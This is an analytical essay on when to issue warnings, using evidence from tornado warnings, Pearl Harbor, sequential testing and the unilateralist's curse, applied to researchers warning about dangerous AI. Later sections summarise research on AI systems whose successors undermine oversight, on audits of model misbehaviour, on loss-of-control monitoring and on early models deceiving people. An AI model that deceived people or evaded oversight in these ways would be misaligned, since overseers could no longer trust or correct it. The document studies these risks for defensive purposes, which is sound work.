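Roulston and Smith's formula for compliance is a guess, and they acknowledge that the value of λ and even the shape of the relationship are poorly understood. They also make compliance depend on the threshold rather than on the false alarms people experience. A threshold of 2% gives a false-alarm ratio of 49% in the uniform case and 93% in the exponential case, yet the formula predicts the same compliance in both. If people react to the share of warnings that turn out false, its predictions could be badly wrong. Roulston and Smith add that people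 may copy their neighbours, or respond mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Most of the field evidence comes from American tornadoes, because the National Weather Service keeps good records and most of its tornado warnings are false alarms. The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for other influences on casualties. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

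Simmons and Sutter's explanation is that people in places with many false alarms ignore warnings, but they did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and those places could also differ in some way that their statistics missed. They found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about equal size, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by trading more false alarms for better detection, or the reverse.

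The weather service has since made that trade anyway. Its false-alarm ratio, detection rate and lead time have all fallen since 2012. A researcher quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said forecasters were using a higher threshold and their skill had not changed. Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in reducing false alarms despite the risk of missing storms.

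Interviews give more direct evidence about behaviour. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, each time within a month of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. According to the published coefficients, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

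Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about this result. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part. Everyone interviewed in the same county also had the same official ratio, so the finding comes from comparing about 17 counties, and a few unusual ones could have produced it.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in total in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

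One weakness of this study is that the counties' ratios were similar. They averaged about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in a county where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Even so, a rough calculation from the published odds ratios and p-values suggests that a ratio ten points higher is unlikely to lower the odds of acting by more than about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Both are much smaller than the 18% from the telephone interviews, so the two studies' results seem to conflict.

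Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation from a computerized aid, and the number of false alarms varied between groups. The 354 participants were psychology students, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

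Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports the main comparison. In one group, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another, 38 of 56 were (68%). The 11 extra recommendations included nine false alarms and two correct warnings. The second group trusted the forecasts less and was less likely to follow the advice, an effect LeClerc and Joslyn describe as moderate. Participants could see the temperature forecast, so some who ignored the advice may have judged that night safe without losing trust in the aid.

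LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly lowering the share of false alarms made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions, and that both very low and very high shares made decisions worse. An official who cancels a few doubtful warnings to win back a sceptical public may therefore see no improvement.

### Why the findings conflict

People do not know how often official warnings are wrong. Respondents in the study by Lim and colleagues put the false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, less than half the true figure, and their estimates did not correlate with the ratio in their own county. In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Studies of actual ratios and studies of perceived ratios therefore measure different things.

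This makes the telephone result harder to explain, because the actual false-alarm ratio predicted what people did but the ratio they perceived did not. People might learn to ignore warnings without being able to say how many had been false, or the counties with more false alarms might differ in something else, such as the kind of storm they usually get. Counties averaged about 13 warnings in five years, so most residents of the southeastern states could hardly have told a ratio of 80% from one of 100%.

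Residents and forecasters also count close calls differently. If a tornado touches down at the far end of a county, the weather service records a hit, while people in a town it missed may remember a false alarm. If a funnel cloud passes overhead without touching the ground, the service records a false alarm, but the people who saw it may feel they had a lucky escape. Residents of two counties with the same official ratio can therefore have very different impressions of the warnings.

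Not everyone blames the forecaster for a false alarm, either. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35% described an alert that should not have been issued. A few people in the second group talked about being lied to. People who thought of false alarms as reasonable predictions reported slightly fewer of them, though the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for other factors. The weather service has no official way of telling the public that a warning was false or why, so people have to decide for themselves whether it was reasonable. Explaining a false alarm afterwards might preserve some trust, but none of these studies tested that.

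Finally, the studies measure different responses. In the southeastern surveys, 58% of respondents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said that it would make them more critical of those warnings. They also reported relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than during a warning. People may say this sincerely and still not take shelter the next time a siren sounds. Deaths and observed behaviour are better measures than intentions, but deaths also depend on how well houses are built and how quickly people can reach shelter.

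A modest cry-wolf effect is likely in some settings, but there is little evidence that a few false alarms will destroy an audience's trust. The largest estimates of the effect come from comparisons between places, and these are also the easiest to explain by something other than false alarms.

### Credibility lost through missed warnings

A warner who raises her threshold to protect her credibility will miss more real dangers, and those misses may also damage her credibility. Roulston and Smith's model leaves this effect out, so a higher threshold always improves compliance in it. If people also lose trust after misses, compliance could be highest at some middle threshold, and a warner already above that point would lose credibility by raising her threshold further.

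Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested the effects of both errors on 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season. In each round they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all in an extreme season unless they had bought protection. They saw the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and then named the most they would pay for protection. Their payment depended on one round chosen at random, so they had a reason to name their true price.

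For nine rounds, one group had accurate forecasts. A second group's system warned too often, and about 58% of its warnings were false, compared with about 25% in the accurate group. A third group's system warned too rarely, and 47% of all its seasons were extreme but had no warning. In the tenth round, every group received accurate forecasts. The table gives the average price, in points, that people were then willing to pay.

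| Earlier forecasts | Warning in round ten | No warning in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Too many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Too many missed warnings | 349 | 202 |

More than doubling the false-alarm ratio reduced what people would pay after a warning by about 8% but did not affect what they would pay without one. The effect lasted, since false alarms in the first three rounds mattered about as much as those in the last three before the test.

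Missed warnings made people spend 19% more when there was no warning and 6% more when there was one. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected people to spend less when there was a warning. They suggest that participants had learned that the system understated the danger and adjusted for it. After a miss, recent experience mattered more than early experience.

Other research suggests that misses reduce trust. Trainor and colleagues describe a survey by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) in which people who thought the weather service missed many tornadoes trusted it less, and people with less trust said they would be less likely to respond to a future warning. In the road-salting experiment, the group with very few false alarms also received fewer correct warnings, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues interpreted its lower compliance as a sign that missed warnings damage trust. The findings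 may differ because people take a forecaster's next warning more seriously if they conclude from a miss that she is too timid, but ignore it if they conclude that she is incompetent.

If an AI researcher stays silent about a fault that later causes a serious accident, people who think she saw the danger and held back may trust her less than if she had given several false alarms. But people might also conclude that the company's reassurances were too optimistic and pay closer attention to the next warning, whoever gives it.

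### How a stated probability affects trust

LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the probability of freezing to the advice worked better than cutting false alarms. Participants who saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A mild night makes a bare recommendation to salt the roads look wrong, but it doesn't discredit a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing, which already allows for mild nights.

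Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that the stated probability had a greater influence than the history of false or missed alarms, with an effect of up to about 1.1 standard deviations compared with at most 0.23. After many false alarms, participants spent less in response to a warning, but they still raised their spending just as steeply as the probability increased. After many missed alarms, they responded less to a warning's stated probability, so they tended to overspend on weak warnings.

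Every participant in that experiment saw probabilities, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without them. For nine rounds, the system with too many false alarms had often given probabilities of 60% to 85% when the true risk was 15% to 40%, yet people still relied on its figures in the tenth round. People can therefore keep relying on a forecaster's probabilities when her record does not justify it, so the warner still has to make sure that hers are calibrated.

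Roulston and Smith give another reason to state probabilities. A forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" has to guess her audience's costs and its tolerance of false alarms. If she gives her honest probability, people can apply their own thresholds, and she has no reason to shade her estimate to protect her reputation. They expect that many forecasters would feel uncomfortable shading their estimates in this way.

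### Credibility in warnings about AI

None of these studies concerned AI, and the differences are too large for their numbers to be transferred. Tornado forecasters have issued some correct warnings, but no warning of an AI catastrophe has come true. If people judge AI warners by their record on catastrophes, the false-alarm ratio among warnings whose period has ended is 100%, whatever threshold the warner used. A higher threshold would reduce the number of false alarms but not that ratio. People in the southeastern counties where every warning had been false did not seem to respond less than others, which is mildly encouraging, but they had all heard of tornadoes striking elsewhere.

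Someone who warns of AI catastrophe could build a record by predicting smaller events. If she publicly predicts that a model will get around a particular safeguard within six months, people can check whether it did. A correct prediction would give her audience some evidence about her judgment, though it would not prove that she is right about catastrophe.

A warning can lose credibility even if it gives no date. Black and Ashley (2011) report that tornado warnings reduced casualties when the lead time was up to about 15 minutes, but that longer lead times went with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible reason is that people decide the warning was a false alarm if no tornado appears soon. People who hear that AI could kill everyone may similarly set their own deadline of perhaps a year or two, and stop listening when it passes. A warner who means "within twenty years" should say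 so. If she is wrong, she will have a definite false alarm on her record, but her audience will have less reason to dismiss her after two years without a catastrophe.

The researcher may also lose credibility even through correct warnings, because outsiders cannot tell a dangerous model that her company repaired in time from a harmless one. By contrast, people can check a tornado warning by looking at the sky or the next day's news. The company could limit the loss of credibility by publishing what its engineers found and saying plainly if they concluded that the model was harmless, but it may be reluctant if the findings are embarrassing or would help someone misuse the model. People may also distrust a warning because of the warner's interests, and an explanation from the same company would not remove that suspicion.

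The value of saved credibility depends on how much the warner will need it later. Suppose the researcher expects to assess ten more models, 5% of them dangerous, and to warn of 93% of the dangerous ones. She can then expect to give about 0.47 correct warnings. If a false alarm now would lower the chance that people heed each one by two percentage points, it would do about 9 units of additional harm, since each correct warning that people heed prevents 980 units. The false alarm then does 29 units of harm instead of 20, and her threshold rises from 2% to 2.9%. The two percentage points are invented, but she can repeat the calculation with any figure she finds more plausible.

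If this is the last model she will assess, she has no later warnings to protect, and her threshold goes back to 2%. The same applies if she believes this model is the most likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe. A weather office that misses one tornado still needs its reputation when it warns of the next, but a reputation for restraint would be useless after human extinction. If she instead expects several dangerous models, each with some chance of being stopped, she has good reason to consider her later warnings when she gives the first.

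Credibility is also partly shared, because journalists and politicians often treat people who warn about AI as a single group. One person's false alarm can therefore hurt the others. Suppose that 20 other people each expect to assess ten models in the same way, and that the researcher's false alarm lowers compliance with their warnings by 0.2 percentage points, a tenth as much as with her own. The total harm to them is about 18 units, twice the harm to her. Counting it raises her threshold to 4.6%. If she considers only her own reputation, she will set her threshold too low from the group's point of view.

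A group can also lose credibility by staying silent. If all its members hold back warnings to protect the group's reputation and a serious but survivable accident follows, they may share the blame for missing it. Nobody has measured how much credibility false alarms or silence would destroy in the case of AI, and the evidence from tornadoes gives no reason to assume that false alarms do more harm.

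## Choosing between warning now and waiting

A researcher who stays silent today can still warn next month. By then she may have better evidence, but people will have less time to act. The simple cost-loss rule treats silence as final, but in practice she usually chooses between warning now and waiting.

Paté-Cornell studied this choice in her 1986 model of warning systems as a tradeoff between the rate of false alerts and the lead time. The warner watches a signal that varies over time and raises the alarm when the signal passes a set level. A lower level gives people more time but causes more false alerts. The best level depends on how much of the loss people can prevent in the time they have and on their memory of past alerts.

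Suppose a river floods a town when it reaches 5 metres, and rises by 10 centimetres an hour. An alarm at 4 metres gives ten hours' notice, and an alarm at 3 metres gives twenty. Suppose also that 50% of alarms at 4 metres are false, and 90% of alarms at 3 metres, because the river often falls again before it floods. If the town can evacuate in eight hours, it gains little from the earlier alarm, but if it needs eighteen, it has to use the earlier one despite the false alarms, because the more reliable alarm comes too late.

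The time needed includes the time an organization takes to pass the message on. Paté-Cornell advises designers of warning systems to ask who hears of a signal, who can suppress it, and how long a response takes. In one of her examples, the insurer State Farm noticed in 1998 that Firestone tyres were failing on Ford Explorers. Ford reacted only after 500 injuries and about 150 deaths. She blames part of the delay on separate warranties. Ford covered the car and Firestone covered the tyres, which made the data harder to filter.

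### The running example over two periods

Suppose a warning today would avert 60% of the 1,000-unit loss, and the chance of danger is 5%. The warning averts 30 units of loss on average and costs 20, a net gain of 10 compared with never warning.

The researcher could instead wait a year for a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and warn only if the test flags her model. By then, a warning would avert only 40% of the loss. These figures, like the others, are invented.

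| | Warn now | Wait, then warn if the test flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she warns | 100% | 14% |
| Chance that she warns of a real danger | 5% | 4.5% |
| Average loss averted | 30 | 18 |
| Average cost of warning | 20 | 2.8 |
| Net gain | 10 | 15.2 |

Waiting is better by 5.2 units. It averts 12 fewer units of loss but saves 17.2 units in warning costs, nearly all of them on harmless models. If the late warning averted less than about 28% of the loss, she should warn now.

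The comparison assumes that the catastrophe does not happen during the year. If more than about 30% of real dangers would strike before the test was ready, waiting would lose its advantage. Waiting for a weaker test, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, would gain 9.5 units, slightly less than warning now.

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. Next year, the researcher should warn only if her probability is above 20/400, or 5%. A flag would raise it to 32% and a clean result would lower it to 0.6%, so she would warn after a flag but not after a clean result. If both results left her above 5%, she would warn next year either way, and would do better to warn today.

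If the test is delayed, she may be right to keep waiting even though she would have done better to warn at the start. Suppose the test is still not ready after a year, and that after a second year a warning would avert only 20% of the loss. Warning at the end of the first year, with no new evidence, would gain nothing, because it would avert 20 units on average and cost 20. Waiting for the late test would still gain 6.2 units, so she should keep waiting. If she had put the chance of this delay above about 58% at the start, she should have warned then.

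She may also be able to warn now and withdraw the warning if the test comes back clean. This averts more loss than waiting does, because people use the whole lead time, but it causes some disruption in every case. It beats waiting if a warning withdrawn after a year costs less than about 10.5 units, roughly half the cost of one that stands. A pause in training might be that easy to undo, but cancelling a product probably would not be. She could also issue a milder interim warning.

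### How the option to wait changes the threshold

If the researcher had to make a final decision now, she would warn at any probability above 20/600, or 3.3%. With the better test due in a year, she should warn immediately only if the probability is above 7.0%, and wait for the test if it is between 0.6% and 7.0%. Below 0.6%, the test would not change her decision, because even a flag would leave the probability below the 5% she needs for a late warning.

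The range in which waiting is best depends on how much a late warning can still do:

| Share of the loss that a late warning averts | Stay silent below | Wait between | Warn now above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% and 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 0.6% and 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.8% and 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% and 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.7% and 3.4% | 3.4% |

As a late warning averts less of the loss, the range of probabilities at which waiting is best shrinks from both ends. It vanishes when the late warning averts less than about 8% of the loss, and the threshold for warning is then 3.3% again. Poorer evidence also shrinks the range. With the weaker test and a late warning that averts 40% of the loss, the researcher should warn now at any probability above 4.8%.

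The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general form of this rule during the Second World War, for inspectors who could keep testing as long as they liked. In his *sequential test*, the inspector multiplies the likelihood ratios of the results so far and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit.

Suppose a quick test flags two-thirds of dangerous models and one-third of harmless ones, and that repeated results are independent. Each flag doubles the odds of danger and each clean result halves them. The researcher warns once she has three more flags than clean results, and stops without warning once she has three more clean results than flags. If the probability of danger starts at 5%, it is about 30% when she warns and 0.7% when she stops without warning. This rule catches eight-ninths of dangerous models, gives a false alarm on one-ninth of harmless ones, and needs seven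 tests on average. If she had to fix the number of tests in advance, she would need 13 to do as well. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average.

In Wald's problem the model is either dangerous or harmless from the start. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a problem now known as *quickest detection*, in which something harmless becomes dangerous at an unknown moment. The observer wants to raise the alarm soon after the change but not before it. If the chance of a change is the same in every period, the best rule is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has happened passes a fixed threshold. The more harm each period of delay does, the lower the threshold.

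Shiryaev's version suits a company that keeps training a model or giving it new tools. Suppose a harmless model has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous each month, and the company runs a monthly test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. After a long series of clean results, the probability of danger is about 0.1%, and a flag the next month raises it to 9%. If the company instead stops testing for a year after those clean results, the probability climbs above 11% without a single flag. A clean result becomes less reassuring over time, and waiting without collecting new evidence delays the decision without making it better informed.

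### Ten days before Pearl Harbor

In late November 1941, US Navy analysts expected a Japanese attack somewhere in the Pacific. A cable of 26 November placed Japan's aircraft carriers near their home ports, and American listening stations then heard nothing from them until the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) asked when an analyst should have alerted her superiors.

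Every twelve hours, their imaginary analyst updates the probabilities of where the carriers are and where they are heading. She projects their movement at 27 knots, which puts Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, at least four and a half days from their port. Then she compares the expected cost of an alert now with that of an alert at each later time. If an alert now has the lowest expected cost, she gives it. Otherwise she waits for the next signal and calculates again.

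The Japanese carriers' radio silence was evidence of where they were. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged silence equally likely if the carriers were in port or crossing the open ocean, and less likely if they were near the Philippines. Each silent day therefore slightly lowered the probability of an attack on Manila Bay and slightly raised the probability of one on Oahu. The Office of Naval Intelligence instead concluded on 1 December that the carriers were still in home waters.

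The model produced an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that the fleet needed two days to respond. Even on 5 December, the model gave only a 0.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within four days. An alert was still justified because Blum and Paté-Cornell had set the loss from a surprise attack there at 100,000 times the cost of the alert, a cost-loss ratio of 0.001%.

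That ratio is the weakest part of the case. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed these costs, and acknowledge that their figures and lead times rest only on their own "sense of history". The date of the alert is sensitive to the assumed loss. They also wrote with hindsight. A July 1941 Army list of likely Japanese objectives left out Hawaii, and Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because other reports had warned that Japan might act unpredictably. They point out that the method covers only crises that somebody has already imagined, and that it cannot correct a mistaken starting probability. The case shows how a small probability can justify an alert, but it is poor evidence that the method would have saved the fleet.

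The analyst in this model also has a different reason to wait than the AI researcher. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that war was certain to come eventually, so an alert could be premature but not false. Their analyst delays because commanders wanted more time to train and bring in reinforcements, which the model represents by reducing all future costs by 1.5% a day. The formula for timing the alert uses only the signals she already has, so it leaves out the value of what she might learn by waiting. For the AI researcher, who expects 95% of models like hers to be harmless, the chance to learn more is the main reason to wait.

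In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue against planning to wait until a warning leaves no room for doubt, as some officials prefer to do. She argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security. In the two-period example, an official who insisted on 90% certainty would ignore even a flag from the good test.

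### The evidence dilemma and the speed of AI

The International AI Safety Report for 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do not work and are hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. In the running example, acting early risks the 20-unit cost of a false alarm, while waiting reduces the share of loss averted from 60% to 40%. The two dangers need not be equal. Waiting a month, for example, usually does less harm before a model's release than after it.

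Waiting is riskier when progress is rapid. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimates that the amount of effective AI labour going into building new AI doubles every three to seven months, with a central figure of five. Suppose a danger begins when that labour reaches eight times its present level, or three doublings. If it doubled once a year, a warner would have three years, and waiting twelve months would use up a third of them. At five months per doubling, she has fifteen months, and the same wait leaves only three, which is too few for a government that needs six months to act. Being wrong by a factor of two about where the danger begins moves the date by only five months, but that is a third of her lead time.

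Rapid progress might also bring evidence sooner, by producing more models to test and more incidents to study. If the year-long test took three months, a warning issued after it would avert more of the loss, and waiting would look better again. The researcher therefore has to compare how quickly tests give results with how quickly models improve. She has no figure for AI progress comparable to the carrier speeds that analysts knew in 1941.

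The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes that governments watch for such an escape with "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies use to track signs of an attack. Each sign would need an estimate of how much time is left once it appears. Blum and Paté-Cornell criticize traditional uses of this method for leaving out trends.

EleutherAI has tried to model how informative such signs would be. Its model divides the AI labour that builds later AI into a cooperative pool, whose successors help people with oversight, and an uncooperative pool, whose successors make oversight harder. In a bad future, the uncooperative pool exceeds 10% of the total. The warning sign is the rate of misbehaviour that audits detect, compared with today's rate. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different assumptions, and 35% of the futures ended well. The next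 table gives the share that ended well after each reading of the warning sign.

| Time of the reading | Detected misbehaviour at or below today's rate | Detected misbehaviour above today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

The later reading is clearly more informative, since these figures imply that the sign's hit rate rises from roughly 88% to 93% and its false-alarm rate falls from roughly 67% to 49%. At five months per doubling, the two readings are about a year apart. But a quarter of the futures in which the uncooperative pool eventually passes 20% do so within five months of the first reading, and in those futures anyone who waited for the second would warn too late.

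The percentages should not guide anyone's decision. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept, and some of its inputs are guesses. It assumes that all the misbehaviour audits find today is the kind that passes itself on to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not yet true. The uncooperative pool settles at about 25% of the total on the central assumptions, but at around 1.5% if only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads in this way. A pool above 10% is also not the same as a catastrophe.

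More generally, a good record never proves safety in this model. For every good future, there is a bad one in which the rate of detected misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good future's rate indefinitely. If the researcher waits until the record shows which future she is in, she may never decide. She should therefore set a date, early enough for people to act, by which she will decide with whatever evidence she has.

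EleutherAI also suggests ways of getting better evidence sooner. If companies kept their old models and the settings in which they were used, auditors could apply new tests to them and learn how much the old tests had missed. In Anthropic's published assessments, newer audits have tended to give the same models worse scores. These results arrive late because they concern last year's models. EleutherAI also suggests building new AI with older, better-understood systems instead of the latest ones, which would slow the work somewhat but give people more time to notice a problem.

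### Whether a vague early warning gets people to act

Waiting can also make a warning more precise, and people may respond better to precise warnings. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, who played a game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a certain amount, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

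Some groups knew that the fund needed $120. The others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132. Each condition had ten groups.

| What the group knew | Average total paid in | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact amount | $119 | 90% |
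| Wide range, no warning | $101 | 42% |
| Vague warning ($84–156) | $109 | 38% |
| Precise warning ($108–132) | $124 | 61% |

Groups given the precise warning paid in significantly more over the last five rounds than groups given no warning. The vague warning had no clear effect. Success at avoiding the catastrophe rose from 42% to 61% with the precise warning, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that a precise warning raises contributions than that it prevents the catastrophe. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger sample would probably have confirmed the increase. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, with a single round of payments, also found that only a very narrow range helped.

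Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid in the $132, or $22 per person, that would have made them completely safe. On average, the groups paid in slightly more than $120, the middle of the range, as if that were the true figure.

These results are a reason to wait if a later warning would improve compliance enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose half of the researcher's audience would act on her warning now, and three-quarters would act on one backed by next year's test. Compared with full compliance, the gain from warning now falls from 10 units to 5, and the gain from waiting falls from 15.2 to 11.4. Even if the late warning averted only 25% of the loss, which is too little to justify waiting when everybody complies, waiting would gain 6.3 units and warning now would gain 5.

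But the players had an easier problem than people who hear a warning about AI. They knew the danger was real, what it would cost them and when the game would end, and were unsure only how much they had to pay. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all might respond even less to a vague warning, and nobody can yet give them a figure as exact as $108–132. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. But the players in their game got the precise warning with half the rounds left.

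## Allowing for other warners and for the warner's own interests

The AI researcher is rarely the only person who could raise the alarm. Her colleagues see the same model, people at other companies watch similar ones, and any of them can warn first. If each person sets a threshold as if nobody else were watching, the group may give far more false alarms than any member would want.

Suppose ten people independently watch a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 65%. To keep the group's false-alarm rate at 10%, each person's rate would have to fall to about 1%.

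Ten people using this strict threshold are still likely to catch a dangerous model. With the better test (d′ = 2), a person with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a hit rate of only 38%, but the chance that at least one of the ten warns of a dangerous model is 99%. A lone observer with a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch 76% of dangerous models.

These figures hold only if the ten warners have independent evidence. If all ten read the same test results and make the same mistakes, the group's false-alarm rate is already only 10%, and cutting everyone's rate to 1% would halve the group's hit rate, from 76% to 38%. Staff at one company are probably closer to this case than researchers who run their own tests at ten different companies.

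The next table gives the best threshold for groups of different sizes, using the costs from the running example. It assumes that the observers are independent and use the better test, and that the company responds in full to a single alarm. Costs are for 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

| Observers | Group's false-alarm rate if all warn at 2% | Total cost | Best threshold for each person | Group's false-alarm rate at that threshold | Total cost |
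|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10,100 | 2% | 30% | 10,100 |
| 3 | 66% | 13,500 | 14% | 17% | 5,900 |
| 10 | 97% | 19,500 | 46% | 8% | 3,200 |

Ten people who each use the best threshold for a lone observer do little better than if they warned about every model, which would cost 20,000. Each should instead warn only if her own evidence implies at least a 46% probability of danger.

If nine colleagues with equally good tests have all stayed silent, their silence is evidence that the model is harmless. Someone whose own test puts the probability of harm at 46% should lower it to 2% after accounting for their silence. That is the threshold she started with, so the group is not accepting a 46% risk.

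The correction therefore depends on how many of the others would speak if they were worried. Her threshold on her own evidence falls from 46% to 14% if only two of the nine would, and back to 2% if none would.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each acts if she judges the step worthwhile. Her estimate equals the step's true value, V, plus a random error. The step goes ahead if the highest estimate in the group is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N people takes a harmful step is

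*1 − F(−V)^N*

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the step's true value is −1. One person would take it 16% of the time, and at least one member of a group of four would take it about half the time, even though nobody in the group is selfish or leans towards acting.

One example from Bostrom and colleagues is close to a warning. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

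They propose that someone who cannot consult the others ask what the step would be worth *if her estimate were the highest in the group*. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly lowers her bid, because winning would suggest she has overestimated the item's value. In their worked example, people should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, and above 1 in a group of four. The 46% threshold in the table comes from the same reasoning.

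Observers who can talk to each other have better options, and Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote came close to the best possible result in their model. In the running example, if ten observers agreed to warn only when at least six had scores above the midpoint between harmless and dangerous models, the cost would fall from 3,200 to about 1,650. If they averaged their scores and made one decision, it would fall to about 1,050. Even a group that always knew the truth would have a cost of 1,000. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

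The curse is milder for steps that people can undo. Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and they overran large areas of farmland. A mistaken warning is usually easier to undo than that release, unless it includes details that help someone misuse the model.

Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the hopeless American position in Vietnam. Most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than harmful ones. But they concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them.

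They also accept that if people are already too deferential, the curse may bring the number of independent acts closer to the right level. That exception could matter more to the researcher than the rule if her company already discourages warnings. Her colleagues' silence would then be weak evidence about the model, and deferring to them even more would make missed warnings more likely.

### Alarms from the most easily alarmed

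The curse also makes the first alarm come earlier in larger groups. Among ten people whose errors follow a bell curve, the most alarmed person is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of the group. Among 1,000 people, the figure is about 3.2. If the evidence of danger grows by one standard deviation a year and everyone uses the same threshold, the first alarm comes about a year and a half before a typical member would give one in the group of ten, and more than three years before in the group of 1,000.

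Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and that others correctly dismiss it. People then find it hard to raise the same alarm again, even after the technology has improved enough to justify it. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names this pattern after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They think the same has happened with deception, because early models deceived people in clumsy, harmless ways and researchers got used to it.

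The arithmetic supports the claim that first alarms tend to be early, but not that all of them are. If nobody is looking for a danger, there may be no alarm until it is obvious. The claim that later alarms fail is a strong form of the cry-wolf effect, and the evidence for that effect is mixed.

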